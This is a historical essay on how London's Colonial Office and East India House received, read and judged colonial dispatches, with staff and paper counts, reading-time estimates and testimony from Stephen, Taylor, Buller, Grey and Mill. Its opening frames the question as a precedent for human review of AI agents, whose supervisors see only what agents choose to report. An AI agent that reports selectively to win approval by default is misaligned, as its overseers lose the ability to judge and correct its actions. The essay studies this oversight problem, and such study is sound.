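# How London's colonial offices handled more dispatches than they could judge, and the parallel with human review of AI agents

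## The two London offices and the path of a dispatch through them

For most of the nineteenth century Britain governed its overseas territories by post. A governor in Quebec, Barbados or Bombay ran his territory from day to day and reported his actions in dispatches, the formal numbered letters that passed between a colonial government and London. Officials in London wrote back to approve, correct or ask for more information. Two offices handled most of this correspondence. The Colonial Office worked for a government minister and dealt with the Crown's colonies. East India House was the headquarters of the East India Company, a trading company that had acquired an empire and governed British India until 1858. "Home office", without capitals, means any London office of this kind, not the department of state called the Home Office.

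It is disputed whether the two offices approved much of what governors did by default. People often say that the offices received more paper than they could read, let alone judge, and that many of the governors' actions stood because nobody in London had looked at them hard enough to object. But good witnesses who worked in the offices, and historians who have been through the files, say that officials read most of what mattered. The dispute now bears on the supervision of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a series of actions such as running commands or editing files. Their supervisors also work largely from what the agents choose to show them. If the offices did approve by default, they are a long and well-documented precedent, but if they did not, the comparison is misleading. Testing the claim requires counts of paper, testimony, the files themselves and the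 law, all of which are hard to interpret without knowing what happened to a dispatch once it reached London.

### The Colonial Office

The Colonial Office began as part of a war ministry. According to British History Online's *Office-Holders in Modern Britain* (1976), a new secretaryship of state for war was created in 1794 and given responsibility for the colonies in 1801, and the two jobs were permanently separated in 1854, during the Crimean War. The secretary of state was a politician, and from 1825 he had two under-secretaries, though their titles became official only in 1831. The parliamentary under-secretary was also a politician and changed with the government. The permanent under-secretary was the senior career official and stayed when ministers changed.

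Below these men, the office had four regional departments from the mid-1820s: North American, West Indian, African and Mediterranean, and Australian. The Australian department soon became the Eastern department because it also handled Ceylon and Mauritius. A senior clerk ran each department. Despite the title, the post carried heavy responsibilities, and in the early 1830s an able senior clerk could in effect do an under-secretary's work.

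Formally, the correspondence was between two people, the governor and the secretary of state. Banton (2008), in *Administering the Empire, 1801–1968*, a guide to the office's records, explains that people living in a colony had to send official letters to London through the governor. When somebody broke the rule, the office usually sent the governor a copy of the letter and asked him to report on it. Large commercial interests could get round the rule through agents in Britain, and the Admiralty, the War Office and the Foreign Office passed on news from their own people. Still, much of what London knew about a governor's conduct came from the governor, and his choice of what to report could be odd. Banton mentions a researcher who looked for records of a major East African famine and found one brief dispatch, asking permission to spend money on relief. Careful reading in London could not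 have recovered what the dispatch left out. Local criticism of a governor, by contrast, was likely to produce a vigorous defence.

Until the 1830s, officials settled many matters in conversation, leaving no record in the files. The two under-secretaries also split the empire between them, so neither saw the whole. James Stephen ended both habits when he became permanent under-secretary in 1836. Under his system, according to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography's essay *The Colonial Office and British North America, 1801–50*, every letter and dispatch went first to the senior clerk or his assistant, together with its enclosures (the reports, accounts, petitions and earlier letters sent with it). It then went to the permanent under-secretary, the parliamentary under-secretary and finally the secretary of state, before coming back down for drafting.

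For example, on 28 February 1854 James Douglas, governor of Vancouver Island, wrote to the secretary of state, the Duke of Newcastle. The previous October Newcastle had sent him a book of regulations and pointed out that he had been ignoring three of its rules on how to write to London. Douglas apologised, said he had not known the forms, and added that he was still unsure whether he had correctly filled in the docket, the sheet that gave a dispatch's writer, date and subject. He numbered the letter 7, since governors started again from 1 each year. Governors also sent a duplicate by the next mail ship in case the first one sank, as Great Unsolved Mysteries in Canadian History's *Colonial Dispatches* explains, so each side could tell from the numbers which letters the other had.

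On arrival a dispatch received a registration number, which its enclosures shared. It then went to the senior clerk, in this case Arthur Blackwood of the North American department, who wrote a minute, a short note giving an opinion or recommending a reply. Until 1868 the office had no special paper for minutes, so officials wrote them on the docket, on a folded-back corner of the letter, or across its face. Blackwood's minute of 11 May reads in full, "Ansr that the Schedule will do very well." He addressed it to Herman Merivale, Stephen's successor as permanent under-secretary, who initialled it the same day. Two days later the parliamentary under-secretary initialled it, as did Newcastle, with a single N. The draft reply is dated 19 May, so the office's part took eight days from Blackwood's minute, while seven months passed between Newcastle's complaint and his acceptance of the apology.

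In the vast majority of cases Stephen, the second man in the chain, wrote the minute recommending an answer, and the two politicians above him only had to note whether they agreed. The papers then returned to him, and he either drafted the letter or told a clerk what form it should take. The draft went back to both under-secretaries and the secretary of state for revision and approval, so a minister could intervene first on the recommendation and later on the wording. After Stephen retired, some of the initial thinking seems to have passed back to more junior staff, as in the minor case of Blackwood's minute. Banton notes that by the late 1860s the man who read an incoming dispatch and recommended a reply was often fairly junior, and that over time it became uncommon for any but the most important business to reach a minister.

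The chain ended with one of a few stock phrases. "At once" was the usual instruction to carry out what had been agreed in the minutes. "Put by" meant that no action was necessary and the papers could be filed. A local law that nobody disputed might receive only two comments, "sanction?" and "at once".

### East India House

The Company's process was more elaborate, because two separate bodies had to agree on the text of a dispatch before it could be sent. Martin Moir describes it in his introduction to *Writings on India* (1990), a volume of papers that the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote for and about the Company, where he worked from 1823 to 1858. The larger shareholders elected the twenty-four members of the Court of Directors, which usually met about twice a week. Each year the directors chose a Chairman and Deputy Chairman, known together as the Chairs, and divided themselves among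 standing committees. There were thirteen main committees when Mill arrived.

The Examiner's Office wrote most of the replies to India for the directors. The Examiner and a handful of assistants each took a branch of the correspondence, such as revenue, justice or relations with the Indian princes. Military business had gone to another department. Drafting the replies was demanding, and the Court had come to doubt that promotion by seniority would produce people able to do it, so in 1819 it brought in three outsiders. They included Mill's father James, who had just published a history of British India, and the novelist Thomas Love Peacock. The younger Mill joined four years later as the most junior clerk, but he drafted dispatches from the start and wrote most of the correspondence on the princely states for the next three decades.

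Parliament created the Board of Control in 1784 to give the government authority over the Company. In practice, the Board's President exercised its powers. The Company had to give him copies of all the letters it received from India and submit every draft reply, which he could alter. On war, peace and diplomacy, he could send secret orders through a committee of the two Chairs and one senior colleague, bypassing the other directors.

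In 1852 James Cosmo Melvill, the Company's Secretary, took a parliamentary select committee through the whole procedure. His account gives this sequence:

1. A dispatch arrives with its enclosures, which India House called a "collection". The collection holds the Indian government's proceedings on the subject and the earlier correspondence. The Secretary's office passes everything to the department concerned.
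2. That department writes an abstract of the dispatch, prints it by lithography, and sends copies to the Chairs and to the directors on the relevant committee.
3. The officer in charge consults the Chairs. If the matter is more than routine, they tell him what line the reply should take.
4. He prepares a draft and submits it to the Chairs with the collection. When the draft suits them they initial it, and it goes to the President of the Board as a "previous communication", which meant that he saw it informally before the directors had formally considered it.
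5. The President returns the draft, with or without changes. The Chairs may accept his changes, accept some of them, or reject them all.
6. The draft lies on the committee's table, generally for a week, with the papers beside it. The committee discusses it and may amend it.
7. The full Court usually takes another week and then debates it. A director who loses the argument can record a dissent.
8. The draft goes to the Board a second time, now officially and with all the papers, dissents included. The Board has to return it within a period fixed by law and give reasons for any alteration.
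9. If the Board has changed nothing, clerks make fair copies, at least thirteen directors sign, and the dispatch leaves for India. If the Board has made changes, the Court either gives way or sends a remonstrance and waits for a final answer.

Officials dealt with urgent questions first. By 1852 an answer to an urgent question often reached India within six months of the question. In the mid-1860s a governor on the Pacific coast of North America also waited about six months for an answer, three for each crossing.

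Melvill was describing his employer's methods to a Parliament that was about to decide the Company's future, and he gave the formal procedure. Practice varied with the person at each step. In an 1854 letter to his wife, Mill complained of the trouble he had in getting drafts past Sir James Weir Hogg, a director who had held the chair. He had to explain and defend a draft, and alter it "so as to spoil it as little as I could". He found Hogg's successors much easier. The initials at step four don't show how carefully the person who wrote them had examined the draft. There is better evidence of attention at step five, since Moir's spot checks suggest that the Board altered most of Mill's drafts on the princely states, though often only slightly. Even slight alterations show that somebody had read the text of the reply, but they are weaker evidence that he had opened the collection underneath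 it.

A secretary of state received the governor's own letter with someone's recommendation attached, but a director first saw a dispatch from India as an abstract written by a subordinate. He could read the original later, when it was left on a table for a week.

### Receiving, reading and judging

Arguments about overloaded offices often confuse receiving a paper, reading it and judging it. An official receives a paper when a clerk enters it in the register. He reads it when he goes through what the governor wrote, and the enclosures too if the case depends on them. He judges it when he forms a view on whether the governor acted rightly and is prepared to say if the governor was wrong.

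These leave different traces. A registration number proves only that the office received the paper. Initials are harder to interpret. They show that a paper reached a man's desk and that he let it pass, but Newcastle's N would look the same whether he had read Douglas's letter, only Blackwood's eight words, or neither. A minute that gives reasons is good evidence of judging, and so is a draft in which someone has struck out a paragraph and written a different one.

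A lack of written reasons, though, is weak evidence that officials did not judge a case carefully. Ministers and clerks in the 1820s may have judged a case thoroughly in conversation and written nothing down. At India House, hardly any record survives of the instructions the Chairs gave before the first draft, when a director's opinion might have counted most.

Stephen's system was very good at receiving papers. He made sure that the relevant documents on every matter, important or trivial, went before the secretary of state, and the parliamentary under-secretary had to read everything that came in. How well the office judged these papers is disputed. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography essay concedes that on routine business the secretary of state usually had only to initial the course his subordinates recommended, but it treats this as an achievement. It argues that a bureaucracy exists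 to build up precedents, so that officials do not have to think through each case afresh and can spend their time on unusual ones. On this view, the minutes on routine papers show less work than went into them.

I think this is right as far as it goes, but applying a precedent counts as judging only if somebody has checked that the new case resembles the old ones, and an official's initials don't show whether he did. If he only recognised the subject on the docket, he relied on the judgment of earlier cases and did not judge this one.

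An act is ratified by default when it stands because the supervisor did not judge it. Three invented cases show some of the ways this can happen. In the first, a governor dismisses his harbour master and reports it to London. A clerk registers the dispatch, but nobody ever answers it, so the dismissal is ratified by silence. In the second, the governor reports a contract for a bridge and encloses sixty pages of accounts. A clerk writes "approve" and three superiors add their initials, but none of the four has turned to page forty, where the contractor charges twice for the same timber. The contract has formal approval, but only through routine signatures. In the third, London has told the governor that he may grant any plot under a hundred acres without asking, and he grants one that includes a village's only well. The grant is valid under this standing permission as soon as he signs it,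 and nobody in London considers it.

A standing permission may be a sensible way to save attention for larger matters, and most harbour masters may deserve what they are given. This is a problem only if the unjudged acts include some that the supervisor would have stopped.

Two similar cases fall outside the definition. An official who reads a dispatch, thinks the governor behaved reasonably and writes "put by" has judged it, however short the note. An act may also stand because officials in London examined it and disliked it but could do nothing about it. Mill told the select committee of 1852 that the authorities at home could set aside very few acts of the Indian government once they were done. He said they could stop corrupt dealings when they detected them, cancel improper appointments, control salaries and put right the grievances of individuals. On general political measures, the most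 useful thing they could still do was comment freely, so that the government in India would know better next time. Many or most of Mill's own dispatches on the princely states therefore approved measures that the men in India had already taken.

A late approval of that sort is easy to mistake for an unread one, because the governor gets his way in both cases. But distance caused the late approval, and more clerks in London would not have prevented it. The type of business can help to tell the two apart. Relations with Indian princes moved too fast for much prior consultation, whereas a new policy on land revenue, the courts or schools could often wait for London's opinion. If such a policy went through without anyone in London judging it, distance is a weaker explanation and overload a more likely one.

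## Counts of paper and staff

If governors' acts stood because the London offices were overloaded, a large amount of paper should have reached London for each person able to deal with it. The Colonial Office counted papers coming in and going out, while the best figures for India House count the replies that one man wrote.

### Papers and clerks at the Colonial Office

The paper counts come from the Colonial Office's *Memorandum on the Colonial Office Establishment* (1886). An official signing himself R. E. finished it that December, when a royal commission was asking the office about its staff, and gave totals for every fifth year from 1866. The earlier staff numbers come from British History Online's list of the office's reorganisations.

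| Year | Papers received | Papers sent | Established clerks | Under-secretaries, with assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1795 | – | – | 6 | 1 |
| 1807 | – | – | 13 | 2 |
| 1816 | – | – | 9 | 1 |
| 1822 | – | – | 10 | 1 |
| 1825 | – | – | 18 | 2 |
| 1848 | – | – | 24 | 3 |
| 1866 | 12,303 | 10,659 | 25 | 3 |
| 1871 | 12,776 | 11,068 | 26 | 4 |
| 1876 | 15,439 | 12,888 | 18 | 5 |
| 1881 | 22,683 | 19,895 | 21 | 5 |
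| 1886 | 23,500 (estimate) | 20,738 (estimate) | 21 | 5 |

Established clerks were the permanent clerks who handled the office's business. The column includes the chief clerk but not registrars, librarians or copyists. The Colonial Office memorandum gives only a combined total of 22,962 papers for 1866, so the figure for papers sent that year is that total minus the papers received. The figure of 12,888 papers sent appears in the text under 1875, but it almost certainly belongs to 1876–7, because adding it to the papers received in 1876 gives exactly the combined total for 1876–7.

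Until 1816 the clerks also handled war business, and their numbers fell when the Napoleonic War ended. Parliament was still pressing for economy in 1822, but the office nearly doubled its clerks over the next three years. Most of the next rise, to 24 in 1848, probably came from reclassifying existing posts. Since 1828 the office had employed a pool of extra clerks, usually five, outside the establishment. In 1848 it abolished the pool, and the lowest established grade had eight clerks, up from three in 1825.

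The paper counts start nearly two decades after James Stephen left the office, so they aren't direct evidence of the load in the years when he was said to see everything. R. E. wrote that the work had doubled in twenty "or even 15" years, which is a little exaggerated. Papers received rose by 91% between 1866 and 1886, and by 84% between 1871 and 1886. About two thirds of the whole increase, counting papers both received and sent, came in the five years from 1876 to 1881. R. E. had a reason to stress growth, since he was explaining why the office's budget had risen from £32,124 to £41,016. But the budget rose by only 28%, much more slowly than the amount of paper.

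The office had just reduced the number of clerks from 26 to 18. It received 491 papers for each established clerk in 1871, 858 in 1876 and 1,119 in 1886.

These counts exaggerate the extra burden. In 1849 a committee of inquiry had recommended that the office separate its mechanical work from its intellectual work and give more of the mechanical work to copyists, and the reorganisation of the 1870s largely did this. According to the Colonial Office memorandum, the 18 clerks of 1876 cost more in minimum salaries than the 26 before them (£9,350 against £7,200), so the office had fewer but more senior clerks. From 1876 a new class of lower-paid clerks registered, indexed and stored the papers. The office also added two assistant under-secretaries between 1866 and 1886.

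Other changes left the remaining clerks with less time. The telegraph bill rose from £100 to £4,000 over the twenty years, and someone had to encode or decode a large share of the telegrams. Colonies now had representatives in London, whose visits to the office took up the staff's time. Self-government in the larger colonies removed one kind of business, but R. E. thought the foreign and international questions that replaced it were more worrying. From December 1882 the secretary of state also took one of the clerks as his private secretary.

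### What left India House

The useful figures for India House concern the Examiner's Office and come from Moir's introduction to John Stuart Mill's *Writings on India*. The introduction combines the Company's staff records with Mill's handwritten list of the dispatches he had drafted.

| Date | Officials drafting replies | Clerks | Dispatches drafted by Mill | Pages they filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
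| Before 1804 | 1 | – | – | – |
| About 1810–20 | 3 or 4 | about 12 | – | – |
| 1823–24 | 4, and Mill as a trainee | 13, including Mill | 10 | – |
| 1837 | – | – | 34 | about 1,200 |
| 1844 | – | – | 88 | about 2,120 |
| 1853 | – | – | 96 | – |
| 1857 | 6 | about 18 | 78 | – |

Until 1804 the Examiner drafted the replies on civil, revenue, military, judicial and political business almost alone, and he was also clerk to the secret committee. Over the next five years the directors moved the military letters elsewhere and gave him two or three assistants. One man probably could not have given close attention to every subject on which three governments in India wrote home. The directors evidently came to agree, though Moir describes them as slow to do so.

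Mill drafted 1,713 dispatches between 1824 and 1858, an average of 49 a year. The yearly count varied widely, from 73 in 1835 to 22 in 1836 and 77 in 1838. It fell in 1836 mainly because Mill's father died that June, and Mill fell ill and took more than three months' leave.

The number of dispatches is also a poor guide to the amount of writing. Mill drafted 34 in 1837 and 88 in 1844, an increase of 159%, but their average length fell from 35 pages to 24, so the number of pages grew by 77%. The pages were in a copyist's widely spaced handwriting.

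If Mill worked a six-day week, took his four weeks' leave and kept the office's hours of ten to four, he had about 1,730 hours a year. That is 86 minutes for each finished page in 1837 and 49 in 1844, including time to read what had come from India. Neither pace seems too fast for him to have thought about what he wrote. In June 1837 he told Thomas Carlyle that he had cleared his arrears and that work was coming in more slowly than he could do it. He was using the spare time to write his book on logic.

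Twenty years later Mill took on much more. William Thornton, the colleague in charge of public works, had a breakdown, and between May 1857 and April 1858 Mill drafted 48 public works dispatches in his place, while running the Examiner's Office and writing more than fifty political dispatches a year. Either the office had a good deal of slack or that year's dispatches got less thought, and the totals don't show which.

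Thornton also left the best clue to the total size of the outgoing correspondence. He recalled that the directors' dispatches filled about ten vellum-bound volumes a year, each five or six inches thick, and that Mill had written two of the ten every year for more than twenty years. If two volumes held between Mill's output in 1837 and his output in 1844, ten held between 6,000 and 10,600 pages. A director who read every page at between one and two minutes each would have needed between 100 and about 350 hours a year, which was demanding but possible. That time covers only the replies, and to know whether a reply was right he also had to open the collection of Indian papers behind it. The collections were almost certainly much longer than the drafts, because Mill's dispatches went through, paragraph by paragraph, events that the Indian governments had already reported in great detail.

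### A year's reading, worked out

The Colonial Office figures allow a fuller calculation for incoming paper. Take 1886, the last year in the series, and suppose that somebody read every paper once, from beginning to end. The assumptions are these:

- The office received 23,500 papers, as R. E. estimated.
- A paper with its enclosures ran to 4 pages in the low case and 12 in the high case. The evidence for this is thin. The British Library's *Secretary of States Despatches 20th April 1886* is a catalogue entry for a bound volume of letters that London sent to the West African Settlements between April and December 1886. The volume has 107 letters in 846 pages, or about 8 pages each. Those letters were going out, though, and incoming papers could be shorter, like a note from another department, or much longer.
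- An official read a page in one minute in the low case and two in the high case. Most of the pages were in handwriting.
- He worked 260 days of six hours, or 1,560 hours a year. The Colonial Office memorandum gives six hours as the customary day for senior staff and two months as their holiday. The 260 days also assume a six-day week and ignore public holidays.
- He did nothing with the paper except read it.

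In the low case, reading the year's papers takes 23,500 × 4 × 1 minutes, or 1,567 hours. In the high case, it takes 23,500 × 12 × 2 minutes, or 9,400 hours. The hours per official depend on how many people shared the reading.

| Who shares the reading | Low case, hours each (share of the year) | High case, hours each (share of the year) |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 established clerks | 75 (5%) | 448 (29%) |
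| The 4 principal clerks | 392 (25%) | 2,350 (151%) |
| The 3 assistant under-secretaries | 522 (33%) | 3,133 (201%) |
| The permanent under-secretary alone | 1,567 (100%) | 9,400 (603%) |

The clerks as a body could have read everything, even in the high case, and still had about 70% of their time left for other work. The permanent under-secretary could not have read everything on either assumption, unless he gave up every other duty and the papers were short. Whether the principal clerks, who headed the divisions, could have done so depends on how long the papers were and how fast they could read.

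The same arithmetic gives a limit for earlier years. A permanent under-secretary who did nothing but read could get through 23,400 papers a year in the low case and 3,900 in the high case. If he spent half his day on minutes, drafts and visitors, the limits fall to 11,700 and 1,950. The office received 12,303 papers in 1866, so by then one man keeping customary hours could not have read them all in half his day, even in the low case. He could also read papers at home, which R. E. left out of his six hours. That matters a good deal for a man with Stephen's habits, so the calculation can't settle how much of the paper he read.

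These limits are crude estimates of review capacity, the number of items that a supervisor can examine properly in a given time. The Colonial Office later gave its own estimate in a memorandum, probably the one that Frederick Graham wrote in March 1903. The National Archives' *Memorandum on the Colonial Office establishment* describes Graham's memorandum as a study of the growing workload. By then a department consisted of a principal clerk, a senior clerk and two juniors, and the office held that such a department could deal satisfactorily with 5,000 registered papers a year. If the hours had not changed, that allowed about 75 minutes of an official's time per paper for reading, searching for earlier papers, writing minutes and drafting the reply.

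On that measure the office of 1886 was just inside the limit. Its 21 clerks had about 84 minutes for each paper, compared with about 190 in 1866, though some of the time in 1866 went on mechanical work that others did later. If the 1886 papers had been split equally among the four geographical divisions, however, each division would have received 5,875, which is over the limit. The two results differ because the divisions of 1886 were larger than the later departments. A division could add a junior clerk, but it still had only one head, and the office set the number of departments by how much one principal clerk could be expected to master.

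By the time of the later memorandum, almost every department was registering well over 5,000 papers a year. With what were in effect seven geographical departments, the office was probably registering well over 35,000. According to the memorandum, the pressure had made the minutes "brief and sketchy" even in simple cases.

### What the totals leave out

In the Colonial Office memorandum, R. E. called the number of papers in and out an almost exact measure of the work of the registry, the section that numbered and stored them, and an approximate measure of the amount of copying. He offered it more cautiously as a test of the office's business as a whole. The later memorandum more bluntly calls the number of registered papers an unsatisfactory criterion, but the only one available.

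One reason is that a registered paper could be almost any size. Governor Douglas's apology for using the wrong forms counted as one paper, and so did a dispatch that enclosed a volume of a colonial legislature's debates. The 12 pages of the high case may therefore be too few, though nobody in London had much reason to read a whole session's debates.

Governors' dispatches were also only part of the total. The National Archives' *Correspondence with the colonies, entry books and registers of correspondence* describes how the office bound its papers for each colony in separate runs for the governor, other government departments and private individuals. All three kinds counted as papers received. If the registry also numbered the governors' duplicates, the same letter counted twice. The bound volumes also exaggerate how much arrived, because from the nineteenth century many of them hold London's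 own minutes and drafts along with incoming letters.

Some errors instead make the counts too low. R. E. excluded semi-official correspondence, the less formal letters that governors and London officials wrote to each other outside the numbered series. A governor might well have raised a delicate problem in these letters first. *Administrators of the British Empire* (2014), a history published on a British government website, also describes "Unregistered" dispatches and letters on subjects outside the other departments' scope. The registry handled these too, and in most cases only the lists of them survive.

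The most important missing figure is the share of papers that needed judgment. R. E.'s clerks could dispose of minor business themselves to a limited extent, and under the later memorandum a principal clerk needed a general knowledge of his department's work only "beyond matters of rule and routine". If, for illustration, three papers in four were routine, the permanent under-secretary would have had 5,875 left to read in 1886, or about 23 for each working day. They would have taken him 392 hours in the low case, a quarter of his year, and 2,350 hours in the high case, in which he would have had to let at least a third of them pass unread. These estimates also assume that the clerks sorted the papers correctly, and the total of 23,500 papers doesn't show whether they ever mistook a serious matter for a routine one.

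## What officials and their critics said

The paper counts don't measure how well officials sorted the business. People who had worked in the two offices, or quarrelled with them, had firm views on this. Most stood to gain if the public agreed with them, and few had seen the whole process they described.

### Two insiders at the Colonial Office

In 1813 the Colonial Office began paying James Stephen, a barrister, to examine colonial laws. He joined the permanent staff in 1825 and was permanent under-secretary from 1836 to 1847. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography quotes him calling himself "the single student and Professor in England of my art", by which he meant understanding the constitutions and laws of some forty colonies. His colleagues might break down under the constant flow of dispatches and leave London, but Stephen stayed at his desk "to give an example". Edmund Harrison, who took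 charge of the North American department in 1839, apparently died of overwork the following year.

Stephen's most candid evidence is the diary he kept from January to September 1846, mostly while William Gladstone, the future prime minister, was secretary of state. An essay on the diary, *James Stephen on Gladstone, 1846*, describes the difficulties of Lord Lyttelton, Gladstone's brother-in-law and his choice for parliamentary under-secretary. Lyttelton was 28 and did not know how much reading the job involved. On his first day, 9 January, Stephen found him yawning after four hours and complaining that he was "breaking down". At half past six Stephen sent Lyttelton a second box of papers, which he thought "would probably break his back". Within days Lyttelton had left for the country. He returned, left again on the 17th, and did not settle into the office until 4 February.

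For most of those four weeks nobody read the dispatches at Lyttelton's stage, so they must either have waited for him or gone on to Gladstone without him. Stephen disliked Lyttelton and enjoyed his distress, but he was writing for himself and had no reason to invent the absences.

He is a less reliable witness about his own workload. He had created much of it by sending every paper through his own hands, and he found it hard to delegate. In 1832, before he had the top job, he complained that the senior clerks had "virtually become under-secretaries" and often dealt directly with the minister. Once he was in charge, he discouraged them from meeting the minister privately. By March 1846 he was complaining that he was "virtually without a colleague", yet when the Treasury agreed to pay for an assistant under-secretary, he called it "the doom of my official importance" and added, not very convincingly,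 that he was glad of it.

James Stephen's health gave way in 1847 and he retired from the Colonial Office. The paperwork was probably one cause among several. He was 58, his son Herbert had died the previous autumn, and the newspapers and his political enemies had been attacking him for years. He was already tired in 1846, when he wrote in his diary, "I think my zeal slackens & that my powers abate."

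After Stephen reorganised the office, according to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, he had neither the time nor the inclination to write the long memoranda on general questions that had earned him much of his influence. This was a less dramatic effect of the workload, but it may have mattered more. If he kept up with the papers, he did so partly by no longer considering what they added up to. Someone would still read about a governor's individual acts, but could easily miss a pattern running through several years of them.

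Despite the volume of dispatches, London did not always have the information it needed. In 1846 Gladstone recalled Sir John Eardley Wilmot, governor of the penal colony of Van Diemen's Land (now Tasmania), with Stephen's strong support. The main official complaint against him was that he consistently reported too little.

Henry Taylor, a poet, joined the office in 1824 and became senior clerk of the West Indian department. In *The Statesman* (1836), a book of advice on how to succeed in government, he explained how a minister with too much business might reduce it. The minister could avoid a decision, push it on to another department, or leave the question until it settled itself. He could also decide after a superficial look and give no reasons, so that nobody would see how superficial the look had been. Taylor thought a man who did all this might earn a reputation for being safe. Parliament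 was unlikely to catch him, because it took notice only when a matter touched party politics or somebody had suffered a glaring injustice.

The unexplained and postponed decisions Taylor describes closely resemble ratification by routine signature and by silence, so his testimony fits the claim about overload better than any other insider's. But he was writing about ministers in general, with a good deal of irony, and he did not identify any dispatch that had gone through in this way. His book also came out in the year Stephen took over, so it can describe only the unreformed office. Taylor had a personal interest too, because he wanted departments to employ more able permanent officials like himself, with the leisure to think, although he turned down Stephen's post when the government offered it to him in 1847.

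Neither man's evidence implies that the whole office was busy. Most of the clerks had light duties and short hours, and the Dictionary of Canadian Biography compares the office to a gentlemen's club. The clerks disagreed, and in 1846 they sent Stephen a letter, which he called "an idle letter", demanding that he account for what he had told Gladstone about the office. If the Dictionary is right, the testimony is consistent with the reading-time estimates for 1886, in that the office had enough people to read the papers but very few at the points where every paper had to pass.

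### Mr Mother-Country

Charles Buller, a Radical MP, had seen the system from a colony. He went to Canada in 1838 as chief secretary to Lord Durham, whom the government had sent to deal with the aftermath of a rebellion. In *Responsible Government for Colonies* (1840), Buller asked who actually exercised the authority of the mother country. He argued that Parliament hardly ever attended to the colonies and that a secretary of state rarely stayed long enough to learn the business. The power therefore fell to a permanent official in a back room of the Colonial Office, unknown to the public, whom Buller called Mr Mother-Country. Buller described him as respectable and hard-working, but devoted to routine and answerable to nobody outside the building.

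Readers took him for Stephen. A biographical note in Colonial Despatches, an online edition of London's correspondence with Vancouver Island and British Columbia, gives "Mr Over-Secretary" as another of Stephen's nicknames. A 1907 Spectator review of a volume of his letters recalled a third, "King Stephen". The reviewer thought he had earned the title because he did more of the governing than most permanent officials, and added that some people with colonial interests had never forgiven his family's campaign against slavery.

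Buller's charge differs from the charge of overload, though people often confuse the two. He objected that the wrong man in London, the official he called Mr Mother-Country, was judging what the governors did, which means that somebody was judging it. His account supports the idea of approval by default only at the top of the office, where the minister initialled whatever his official had recommended.

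Sir William Molesworth, another Radical MP, came closer to complaining about overload. In March 1838 he asked the House of Commons to declare that it had no confidence in the colonial secretary, Lord Glenelg, and argued that no single man could know enough about so many scattered colonies to govern them. Glenelg was open to this criticism because he relied heavily on Stephen, a boyhood friend, and from 1835 to 1837 the cabinet based some of its discussions on memoranda that Stephen had written. Ten years later Molesworth attacked the cost of the colonies and called for a royal commission on their administration.

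Neither Buller nor Molesworth had worked in the Colonial Office when they made these charges. Both belonged to the Colonial Reformers, a group around Edward Gibbon Wakefield that promoted organised emigration and self-government for settlers. The office repeatedly objected to the group's schemes, and the group's case for self-government grew stronger when London appeared to judge colonial matters badly.

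Buller's argument was also going out of date as he published it. According to the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, the major Canadian questions had moved from the office to the cabinet by the late 1830s, and the ministers who followed Glenelg in 1839 needed little instruction on them from Stephen. In 1846 Gladstone looked into Stephen's room to tell him who the new governor-general of Canada would be. But ministers still usually based their decisions on Stephen's minutes when dealing with appointments, minor spending and legal technicalities. Buller's argument therefore largely held for the ordinary business of the empire, but mostly not for Canada, the colony he knew best.

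The third Earl Grey, secretary of state from 1846 to 1852, answered for the ministers in *The Colonial Policy of Lord John Russell's Administration*, whose first preface he dated December 1852. He dismissed the notion of "some mysterious influence within the walls" of the office that stopped every minister from doing right. He wrote that the main responsibility for errors was the minister's and that no part of it fell on the staff. He said his officials had never tried to influence him improperly and had helped him loyally even with measures he adopted against their advice. If the office had a fault, he thought, it was inconsistency, because successive ministers held such different views. He argued that when ministers of opposite parties had all refused the same demand, their agreement showed how unreasonable the demand was.

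This last inference is weak, because ministers of opposite parties would also refuse the same demand if the same permanent official had advised each of them to refuse it, which was Buller's theory. Only cases where a minister went against the official's advice can distinguish the two explanations. Grey implied that there had been some, and according to Colonial Despatches, ministers frequently overruled Stephen on questions that were causing a fight in the Commons. They seldom did so on quieter business, where Grey's argument cannot show whether a minister agreed with the advice or did not look into it.

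While still Lord Howick, Grey had forced Glenelg to dismiss Stephen's predecessor and promote Stephen, and he had taken many of his own views from Stephen. A minister who already agrees with his adviser is unlikely to notice the adviser's influence. But Stephen retired in 1847, so most of Grey's praise must be for the officials who served him afterwards.

In a second preface, dated April 1853, Grey answered critics who had implied that he knowingly let the directors of the New Zealand Company, a private body that organised settlement there, get away with fraud. The first charge against the directors was that they had misled settlers at Nelson by sending out a legal opinion in the Company's favour and concealing another that went against it. A commissioner who watched the Company for the government reported this in 1848. Grey demanded an explanation from the directors and found it satisfactory,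 but he still sent both opinions to the governor and asked him to arbitrate. The second charge was that the directors had misused public money that the Treasury had advanced for colonisation. Grey replied that a secretary of state could have no personal knowledge of how they spent it, and that he had a right to rely on their spending it properly so long as the commissioner reported nothing to the contrary.

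By his own account, Grey looked into the matter that somebody had reported and let the other stand because nobody had reported it. He defended this approval by silence as the proper course. It was reasonable if the commissioner was checking the accounts, but a commissioner who was not checking them would have been silent too. Molesworth, a minister himself by 1853, did not press for closer scrutiny either. He told the Commons that further inquiry was unnecessary because the printed papers had already proved the charges. Grey could not understand why a government that believed this took no steps to get the money back.

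### The Company's critics and its best witness

The East India Company faced its own critics in 1853, when Parliament was deciding whether to leave it in charge of India. John Bright and other reformers complained that government by two bodies, the Court of Directors and the Board of Control, was slow, and that nobody could tell which of the two to blame. In a long speech that June, recorded in Hansard, John Blackett, MP for Newcastle, relied heavily on papers the Company had supplied to Parliament. He openly wanted the Company removed from Indian government altogether.

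His strongest example was the transit duties, tolls on goods moving inside Bengal. The governor-general had abolished them in 1788, but the Company brought them back in 1801, and by the 1830s there were some sixty toll posts within twenty miles of Calcutta. In 1825 the official Holt Mackenzie urged the directors to abolish the duties. They strongly condemned the system but did nothing. In 1833 Charles Trevelyan reported on extortion at the posts. Lord Ellenborough, President of the Board from December 1834 to April 1835, pressed the directors to act on the report, but they replied that they would rather leave the matter to the governor-general. (Hansard dates Ellenborough's letter March 1834, but he was out of office then.) The Board then sent a sharp letter telling them to have the duties abolished. Meanwhile an official in northern India had acted on his own initiative.

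If Blackett's account is right, the directors did nothing for at least nine years about a practice they thought indefensible. That is good evidence of slowness, but it does not show that papers went unread, because the directors had received the complaint and formed a view of it. It is also stronger evidence against the Company than against double government, since the Board, the second of the two bodies, finally forced a decision.

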